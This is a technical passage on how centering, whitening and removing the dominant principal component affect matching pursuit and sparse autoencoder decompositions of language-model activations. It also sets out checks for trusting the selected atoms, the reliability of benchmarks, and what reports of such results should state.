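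Simon and colleagues also tried partial whitening, replacing each variance λⱼ with λⱼ^(1−α), where α = 0 means centering alone and α = 1 means full whitening. The share of unused atoms reached zero at α ≈ 0.6. At that setting, a direction that starts with 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times as much. Partial whitening is therefore an alternative to a ridge for limiting how much the weakest directions are amplified.

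Most layers don't need whitening. In 14 of 19 models, centering alone brought the share of unused atoms below 3% even at the worst layer. Four of the other five models, all except Evo1, still had 21 to 26% of their atoms unused at the worst layer, which was always layer 1. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. But three layers under that limit had almost no unused atoms after centering, so a low effective rank is a reason to check for unused atoms but doesn't prove that there are many.

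These numbers describe random atoms before training. The argument about score variance also applies to the first round of matching pursuit. On centered Evo1 activations, that round would probably keep picking the same few atoms from a random dictionary. But giving atoms an equal chance of being picked doesn't make them meaningful, and a trained dictionary may already have adapted to the uneven variance.

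### Whitening compared with removing PC1

If a single direction causes the imbalance, removing it from the activations and restoring it afterwards is a more limited remedy. Delisle and Tan compared this with whitening in TopK SAEs, using 64 coefficients per token for each method, including the one that stores PC1. The content error, which leaves out PC1, and the total error are in percent of the respective variance:

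| Model | Content error: standard | PC1 removed | Whitened | Total error: standard | PC1 removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3 | 20.2 | 19.6 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 4.40 | 4.34 | 4.91 |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening lowered the content error by 39.4% and removing PC1 lowered it by 37.6%. Whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, probably because errors along PC1 are small in whitened space and become large again when the whitening is undone. The larger total error seemed to do little harm to the model's predictions. When the reconstructions replaced the activations, the prediction loss was 2.465 nats for both methods, compared with 2.505 for the standard SAE.

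In the other three models, neither method changed the content error by more than about 2%. In GPT-2, whitening raised the prediction loss slightly, from 4.114 to 4.136.

The ridge makes the Qwen result less informative about full whitening. Only about 0.12% of Qwen's variance lies outside PC1, and the ridge was 0.01% of λ₁, so at most a dozen other directions can have a variance above the ridge. The thousands of remaining directions kept nearly their original proportions. Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen was therefore close to shrinking only PC1 and a few other strong directions, which may explain why the result resembles that of removing PC1. In Gemma-2-2B, the ridge was about as large as the average variance outside PC1, so whitening changed the other directions more, and the content error didn't improve.

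### Learning the space in which atoms are matched

A network can also learn the map instead of computing it from the covariance. The Matched Filter SAE of Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues takes its name from communications engineering, where a matched filter detects a known signal by taking the inner product of the input with a template. This is optimal only if the noise is white, so engineers whiten the input first. In the SAE, a learned matrix Wₑ and offset bₑ take the place of whitening and centering:

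1. Map the activation to z = Wₑx + bₑ.
2. Score every atom by ⟨d, z⟩, where all atoms have length one.
3. Keep the k atoms with the largest positive scores, and use the scores as coefficients.
4. Add up the selected atoms times their coefficients, and map the sum back with a second learned matrix and offset.

With Wₑ = W and bₑ = −Wμ, step 2 would compute the whitened scores. The SAE may not learn this solution, because training adjusts the maps and the atoms together to reconstruct the activation well with k atoms. It can leave a low-variance direction small if amplifying it doesn't improve reconstruction.

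Unlike an ordinary TopK SAE, the Matched Filter SAE has no separate encoder direction or bias for each atom. It uses the same atom for detection and reconstruction, and the two differ only through the learned maps. This makes it more similar to pursuit than other one-pass SAEs are. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues describe its selection as the first step of nonnegative matching pursuit, applied to all atoms at once. The SAE doesn't update the remainder between picks. They cite earlier work in which such updates improved reconstruction on language models but not sparse probing.

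They trained the SAE on layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B with about 29 million tokens. With 16,384 atoms and 40 or 80 of them active, it beat the available TopK and Gemma Scope SAEs on SAEBench's sparse probing, even though some of the TopK SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens. On a broader collection of 113 classification data sets, its advantage was marginal, and in one comparison with 32,768 atoms, another recent design did better at layer 20. Between 62% and 89% of the atoms were in use, without an extra loss to revive unused ones.

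Removing the two learned matrices made probing significantly worse in a test at layer 12, so the map contributes to the result. The test did not compare the map with PCA whitening, however, so the benefit of learning it remains unclear. Running OMP on z with the same atoms would show whether a learned space also helps pursuit. This would be straightforward, since the atoms already have length one and serve for both selection and reconstruction.

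### What a whitened atom means

In whitened pursuit, each atom has one direction for reconstruction, d, and another for detection, Σ⁻¹d. For the atom a = (0.96, 0, 0.28) from the first example, Σ⁻¹a is (0.0096, 0, 0.28), so pursuit detects the atom almost entirely from the third coordinate, although the atom lies mostly along the first. Someone who wants to add the concept to an activation should use d. An atom learned in whitened space has to be multiplied by W⁻¹ before it is added.

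Whether whitening improves the interpretation depends on how variance relates to what the network uses. Covariance measures how activations vary across a set of texts, not which differences later layers respond to. PC1 often holds nearly all the variance but little information about topic or sentiment, which is a good reason not to select atoms based on variance. The same reasoning counts against making all variances equal, since whitening amplifies a low-variance direction whether it contains a rare but important concept or noise that later layers ignore. Simon and colleagues also caution that directions with more variance may contain more of the structure worth decomposing.

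Measuring the network's response directly avoids this ambiguity. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues used the averaged Jacobian J behind the J-lens, a matrix that describes how a small change in an activation affects the final layer on average. In Gemma-2-2B, they kept the 1,536 directions with the largest effects and discarded the other 768. Even without an SAE, sparse probing worked better on the projected activations than on the originals. But the discarded directions still contributed to the model's predictions. When the projected activations replaced the originals, the model kept 95% of its predictive performance at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, on a scale where replacing them with a zero vector scores 0.

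Pursuit could use J more gradually by replacing W with it, which gives the score ⟨Jd, Jr⟩ / ‖Jd‖. Differences that don't affect the final layer would then have little influence on which atom it picks. But J is an average over many contexts, so this score could miss a direction that matters only in some of them. Other methods also replace the covariance of the activations with information about the model's output. The "causal inner product" that Feucht describes whitens with the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to score output tokens. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) uses a variant of OMP that scores candidate interventions by their estimated effect on a chosen behavior.

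## Checking whether the selected atoms can be trusted

Matching pursuit returns a list of atoms for any activation, even one that contains only the mean and some noise. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the list describes the token. The checks below reveal more, and they run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| How often pursuit picks each atom on unrelated texts | The shared mean decides the picks |
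| Cosine of the picked atoms with the mean and PC1 | The atoms rebuild an offset or a spike |
| Overlap of the picks with and without each preprocessing step | The result depends on a single preprocessing choice |
| Picks after estimating the mean and covariance on other text | The sample is too small or unrepresentative |
| Picks after removing a random direction | Any small change alters the list |
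| Effect of ablating or patching an atom | The model doesn't use the atom as its label suggests |

### Frequent atoms and their directions

The first check is to run pursuit on several thousand tokens from unrelated texts and count how often it picks each atom. If pursuit spread 20 picks per token evenly over 16,384 atoms, it would pick each atom on 0.12% of tokens. An atom picked on 60% of tokens gives little information about any one of them, though it may still track something real, such as the position in a sentence. If its coefficient hardly varies, that suggests the atom rebuilds an offset. In the earlier example with μ = (10, 0), OMP gave atom a the coefficient 16.7 on every token, however much of concept b the token contained.

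Counting the first picks separately helps because the mean has its full influence before pursuit subtracts anything. Counting by token position also reveals atoms that appear only on the first token of a text, which suggests spikes.

For the cosines, the number of dimensions sets the scale. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.02 with the mean or PC1. The cutoff that Delisle and Tan use for PC1, a squared cosine of 0.01, corresponds to an absolute cosine of 0.1, about five times as much. But many slightly aligned atoms can rebuild the mean together without any of them reaching the cutoff. Adding up their contributions shows this:

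T = Σ cᵢ⟨dᵢ, μ̂⟩

If T is close to ‖μ‖ on nearly every token, the atoms are rebuilding the mean, and the number of atoms that contribute to T is the number of picks this uses. Raw stored activations all have a high cosine with the mean, so their cosines with it become informative only after centering.

### Comparing lists from different runs

The overlap of two lists A and B is the number of shared atoms divided by the number of atoms in either list:

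J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of 20 atoms with 15 in common share 15 of 25 distinct atoms, an overlap of 0.6. An atom should count as shared only if its coefficient has the same sign in both lists, since an uncentered mean can reverse the sign. If the dictionary contains near-duplicates, matching atoms by cosine similarity is fairer, for example with Delisle and Tan's threshold of 0.7.

Changing one preprocessing step at a time shows which step matters. If the lists of atoms selected before and after the change overlap heavily, the interpretation doesn't depend on that step, though a low overlap doesn't show which list is right. After a fixed number of rounds, the selected atoms must be the same if we multiply the vector that pursuit starts from by a positive constant, or if we replace PCA whitening with ZCA whitening. These two comparisons therefore test the code, since any difference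 not caused by a near-tie is a bug.

The fourth check estimates the mean, PC1 and the covariance from other text and uses the same measure to compare the selected atoms. The split should be by text rather than by token, because tokens from one text resemble each other. Delisle and Tan likewise resampled whole articles 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of their recurrence rates. If two halves of the same corpus give different atoms, the user needs more tokens or, when whitening, a larger ridge. If the halves agree but estimates from news and from program code give different atoms, the sample is large enough, and the selected atoms describe how a token differs from one particular kind of text.

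Removing a random direction instead of PC1 shows how much change any small disturbance would cause. In DINOv2, Delisle and Tan found that removing PC1 lowered an SAE's content error from 0.343 to 0.333. Removing a random direction gave 0.344, so the small improvement was specific to PC1.

The random direction has to be perpendicular to PC1. For a random direction u, the variance of ⟨u, x⟩ is Σ λⱼ⟨u, vⱼ⟩², where vⱼ is the j-th principal component. Each squared cosine is 1/m on average, so PC1's share of this variance is about w₁, the same as its share of the total. In GPT-2, 97% of the variation along a random direction comes from PC1. In Delisle and Tan's regressions, PC1's coefficient explained 17% of the variance in token position in GPT-2, and the better random directions explained 21%. For directions perpendicular to PC1, the figure fell to 8%.

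This matters for pursuit too, because in the earlier example with a spike of 2,977 in 2,304 dimensions, removing a random direction that isn't perpendicular to the spike would typically change the spiking activation by about 62, more than the content's length of 48.

PC2 is a harder control to beat than a perpendicular random direction, because the random direction holds so little variance. When Delisle and Tan edited activations inside GPT-2, removing PC2 raised the prediction loss by 0.29 nats, compared with 0.01 for a random direction and 0.80 for PC1.

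### Ablating and patching atoms

Only an intervention shows whether the model uses a direction. Dictionaries for transformers are also usually too redundant and correlated for recovery theorems to apply, so Zhang treats the atoms an OMP variant selects as proposals. Each proposal is then tested by intervening in the running model and measuring whether the target behavior changes, whether other behavior stays the same, and how large the intervention has to be.

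The simplest intervention is ablation, which subtracts an atom's contribution cᵢdᵢ from the activation. It can mislead when atoms cancel each other, as SAE atoms that share the reconstruction of PC1 do. Delisle and Tan ablated the 50 most important atoms of an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B one at a time and then all together. The table gives the increase in prediction loss in nats:

| Removed from each atom's contribution | One at a time, added up | All together |
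|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| The part along PC1 | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| The part outside PC1 | 5.07 | 1.98 |

Removing a single atom mainly upsets the cancellation, while removing all 50 does damage mainly because PC1 is missing. Someone who ablates the atoms only one at a time would therefore conclude that they represent something outside PC1.

The replacement value also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced an atom's coefficient with another value it takes when active, instead of with zero, the rate at which the 50 most important atoms in GPT-2 recurred across training runs rose from 5.5% to 83%. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the rate only from 6% to 27.5%.

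Patching replaces coefficients with those from another text, the donor:

x′ = x + λ Σ (cⱼ(donor) − cⱼ(x)) dⱼ

The sum runs over the atoms under test, and λ sets the strength. The part of x that pursuit left unexplained stays unchanged. Pursuit usually selects different atoms for the two activations, and OMP's coefficient for each atom depends on which others are selected. Refitting both activations on the union of the two sets of atoms makes the coefficients comparable.

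### What the total reconstruction error hides

When PC1 holds nearly all the variance, a dictionary can reach a very low error by reconstructing PC1 and little else. To see how much this hides, split the error x − x̂ into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole error. PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance and the content holds 1 − w₁. If each error is a fraction of the variance it refers to, then

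total error = w₁ · (error along PC1) + (1 − w₁) · (content error)

If the dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero, and

content error ≈ total error / (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had a total error of 0.00037, so they explained 99.96% of the variance. PC1's share was 0.99888, which leaves 0.00112 for the content, and 0.00037 / 0.00112 is about 0.33. The SAEs missed a third of the content's variance. In nine models, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. Four of them show how the two errors can rank dictionaries differently:

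| Model | PC1 share | Total error | Content error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The SAEs for Qwen look 180 times better than those for Gemma-2-9B by total error, but they reconstruct the content less well. They did learn something about the content. For comparison, keeping each token's 64 largest principal-component coefficients, excluding PC1, left 47% of the content's variance unexplained in Qwen.

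The approximation fails if the dictionary reconstructs PC1 badly, which can easily happen when pursuit uses vocabulary directions. Delisle and Tan found this in a released SAE for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, whose developers had excluded extreme activations from training. On all tokens, its total error was 1.02 and PC1's share was 99.71%. The formula gives a content error of about 350, but the measured value was 178, so roughly half of the total error lay along PC1. Computing the content error directly avoids the problem and takes only one extra projection.

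### Interpretability after removing PC1

A lower content error would be of little use if the atoms were no easier to interpret. Delisle and Tan used three tests to compare SAEs trained with and without PC1. All three tests used one-pass encoders, so they are relevant to matching pursuit mainly as evidence about the dictionaries it might use.

The first test measured how well a language model could explain the atoms. One model described each atom from texts that activate it, and a second model used the description to predict whether the atom was active on other texts. The score is the probability that the second model ranks a text with the atom above one without it, so 0.5 means guessing. For the 100 most important atoms, removing PC1 changed the average score as follows:

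| Model | Qwen explains, Mistral predicts | Mistral explains, Qwen predicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 → 0.74 | 0.63 → 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.73 |

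Scores for randomly chosen atoms changed by about 0.03 at most, so the effect is limited to the top of the importance ranking. Llama's PC1-aligned atoms fire almost only on the start-of-text token, which is easy to describe, so its scores may have dropped because removing PC1 removes these easy cases. The gains for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B disappeared when the comparison texts activated a similar atom and Mistral wrote the explanations.

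The second test trained classifiers on 20 atoms for the four text-classification tasks described earlier. Removing PC1 changed average accuracy across the tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. Individual results ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.1. The classifier can use informative atoms from anywhere in the dictionary, so a few dozen bad atoms hardly affect its accuracy.

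In the third test, patching, Delisle and Tan chose up to five of the 50 most important atoms and replaced their coefficients with those from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. They counted an edit as successful if it made the model switch between "is" and "are", and if copying coefficients from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not.

| Model | Standard ranking | PC1-aligned atoms excluded | SAE trained without PC1 |
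|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The middle column is the most relevant to pursuit because it uses the same dictionary as the standard ranking. That dictionary already contained the useful atoms, but atoms that rebuild PC1 filled all the top places in the standard ranking. A single atom did nearly as well as five. Doubling the strength of the edit raised success in Pythia-1.4B to about 72%, while the standard ranking stayed at 0%.

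The rates depend on the protocol and the task. In a second version, which edited the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, success in Pythia-1.4B was 67% with either remedy, but Pythia-6.9B stayed at 0% throughout. On a different task, identifying who receives an object in a sentence, the remedies helped noticeably only in GPT-2, where success rose from 0.4% to 10–12%.

### Good reconstructions from wrong atoms

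Even without a dominant direction, a better reconstruction can come with worse atoms. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained five types of SAE on artificial activations that are sums of known directions. They used 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some directions occurred together, or only when a more general one was active. The SAEs had 4,096 atoms, fewer than the number of true directions, as is probably also the case for SAEs trained on language models.

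MP-SAEs explained the most variance, but their atoms matched the true directions poorly and were poor at detecting when a true direction was active. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of atoms to each reconstruct the activation on their own, had the best atoms despite reconstructing poorly. Their detection F1 score peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations.

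Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then packed the same number of directions into spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. The directions overlap more in smaller spaces, and the other SAEs explained less variance there. MP-SAEs explained more variance in smaller spaces, even though their atoms became less accurate.

Matching pursuit can remove part of a vector even with random atoms, especially in low dimensions. The best of 4,096 random atoms typically has a cosine of about 0.22 with an arbitrary vector in 256 dimensions, but only about 0.09 in 1,536. The first pick therefore removes about 5% of the squared length in the smaller space and 0.8% in the larger one. Pursuit can search again for the best match after every subtraction, which a one-pass encoder can't. Running pursuit with random atoms on the same activations shows how much of the explained variance comes from chance matches.

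This version of the MP-SAE subtracts no bias, but the offset in these artificial data has a length of only 0.5, compared with about 28 for an average activation. Centering therefore wouldn't fix the weakness that the experiment reveals. The experiment tests atoms learned through pursuit and doesn't show that pursuit fails on a dictionary that is already correct.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) separated the effect of the dictionary from that of the method that selects the atoms. It used FISTA, an iterative solver for the Lasso. With the true dictionary, a classifier using FISTA's output detected a concept in new combinations with about 97% accuracy, for up to 10,000 concepts. With a frozen SAE dictionary, replacing the encoder with FISTA did not meaningfully improve the recovery of the true concepts, because the atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Mendoza-Smith's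 finding that OMP lowers the reconstruction error on frozen dictionaries is compatible with this, since a better solver can fit the activation more closely with the same wrong atoms.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

The true atoms of a real model are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect benchmarks such as SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested these benchmarks by running each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For classification with a single atom, the scores of two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 to tell them apart reliably from one run of each. A newer version of this evaluation, with 113 data sets instead of five, lowers the threshold to 0.004.

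Two of the scores, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, fail more basic tests. Both got worse during training when the evaluation removed 500 atoms, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary with exact coefficients below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation with 10 atoms had almost no correlation with how well the atoms matched the true directions. Chanin recommends against using either score. Whitening's gain in sparse probing, about 0.055, is above the noise threshold, but its gains in disentanglement were measured with these two scores.

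Sparse probing tracked the accuracy of the atoms, but its scores can reach a ceiling. With 16 atoms, nearly every trained SAE detected single known directions with more than 99% accuracy, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites research in which dictionaries of random directions did as well as trained SAEs on automated explanations, sparse probing and causal edits, so a random dictionary is a useful baseline for these tests too. Leask and colleagues doubt that benchmarks designed for SAEs apply well to other methods, which adds uncertainty to the results for pursuit.

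### How published methods prepare their data

Published methods differ in their preprocessing, and some papers don't describe it. *Head Pursuit* (2025) applies a version of OMP to the outputs of an attention head on many inputs at once. Each round picks the atom with the largest sum of absolute scores over all inputs, so every input gets the same atoms. The pseudocode starts from the uncentered outputs. If the outputs share a large mean, its contribution to an atom's score has the same sign on every input and doesn't average out.

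In the table, a dash means that the step is unconfirmed, not that the method omits it:

| Method | Subtracted from the input | Scaling of the input | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITDA | not stated in the main text | not stated in the main text | stored activations, scaled to length one, centering not stated |
| MP-SAE | learned bias, or nothing in SynthSAEBench | standardized in the test on a language model | learned through pursuit |
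| DB-KSVD | — | — | learned by alternating pursuit and refitting |
| SpLiCE | image mean | length one | text embeddings minus their own mean, scaled to length one |
| COMP | image mean | length one | text embeddings minus their own mean, scaled to length one |
| Head Pursuit | nothing in the pseudocode | none in the pseudocode | length not stated in the pseudocode |

SpLiCE and COMP both have to deal with CLIP's separate image and text means. They describe their preprocessing in the most detail, probably because decomposition works visibly worse without it.

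### An experiment that would isolate preprocessing

No published study seems to vary the preprocessing while keeping both the pursuit algorithm and the dictionary fixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed but changed the solver. SpLiCE's comparison with and without centering comes close, but it changed the atoms along with the images and used the Lasso. The missing experiment would be fairly cheap, since it requires no training:

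1. Choose three layers: one with a high γ, one with strong spikes and one with neither.
2. For each layer, take a released SAE decoder and a set of vocabulary directions. The decoder may favor the preprocessing used in its training, while the vocabulary directions were not fitted to activations.
3. Run OMP for 32 rounds with absolute scores on the same tokens under every condition: raw, minus the mean, minus the geometric median, with PC1 also removed, and whitened with a ridge. Removing a random direction perpendicular to PC1 serves as the control.
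4. Choose an atom d that pursuit doesn't pick on a token, add c·d to the activation, and find the smallest c at which pursuit picks d with a positive coefficient.
5. Compare these thresholds, along with the content error, the pick frequencies and the effects of patching.

The fourth step tests pursuit on real activations where the right answer is known. If raw activations need a much larger c than centered ones before pursuit picks the added atom, the mean is obscuring content. Because the added atom is artificial, patching is still needed to test whether the atoms that pursuit picks without any addition matter to the model.

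### What to state when reporting pursuit results

Vocabulary atoms computed from a model's unembedding, the matrix of output weights for the vocabulary, can differ between software versions. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting transformers, used to center this matrix when it loaded a model. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), it has not done so by default since version 4.0.0, released in September 2026.

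A report that others can check and repeat should state:

- the model, the layer, whether the activation comes before or after normalization, and the software version
- the text, the context length, the start-of-text setting and any tokens left out
- γ, PC1's share of the variance, and the ratio of the longest to the median activation
- the vector subtracted from the activations, the number of tokens behind it, and whether the atoms received the same treatment
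- any direction removed, and whether the atoms kept their component along it
- for whitening, the sample behind the covariance, the ridge, and the space in which the final refit took place
- the source, number and lengths of the atoms, and the dictionary's coherence
- the pursuit variant, the treatment of negative scores, the refit and the stopping rule
- the total error and the content error, each for ordinary and for spiking tokens
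- the most frequently picked atoms, and the overlap of the lists with and without each preprocessing step
- the results for a random direction and a random dictionary
- for interventions, the replacement value, the strength and the control text
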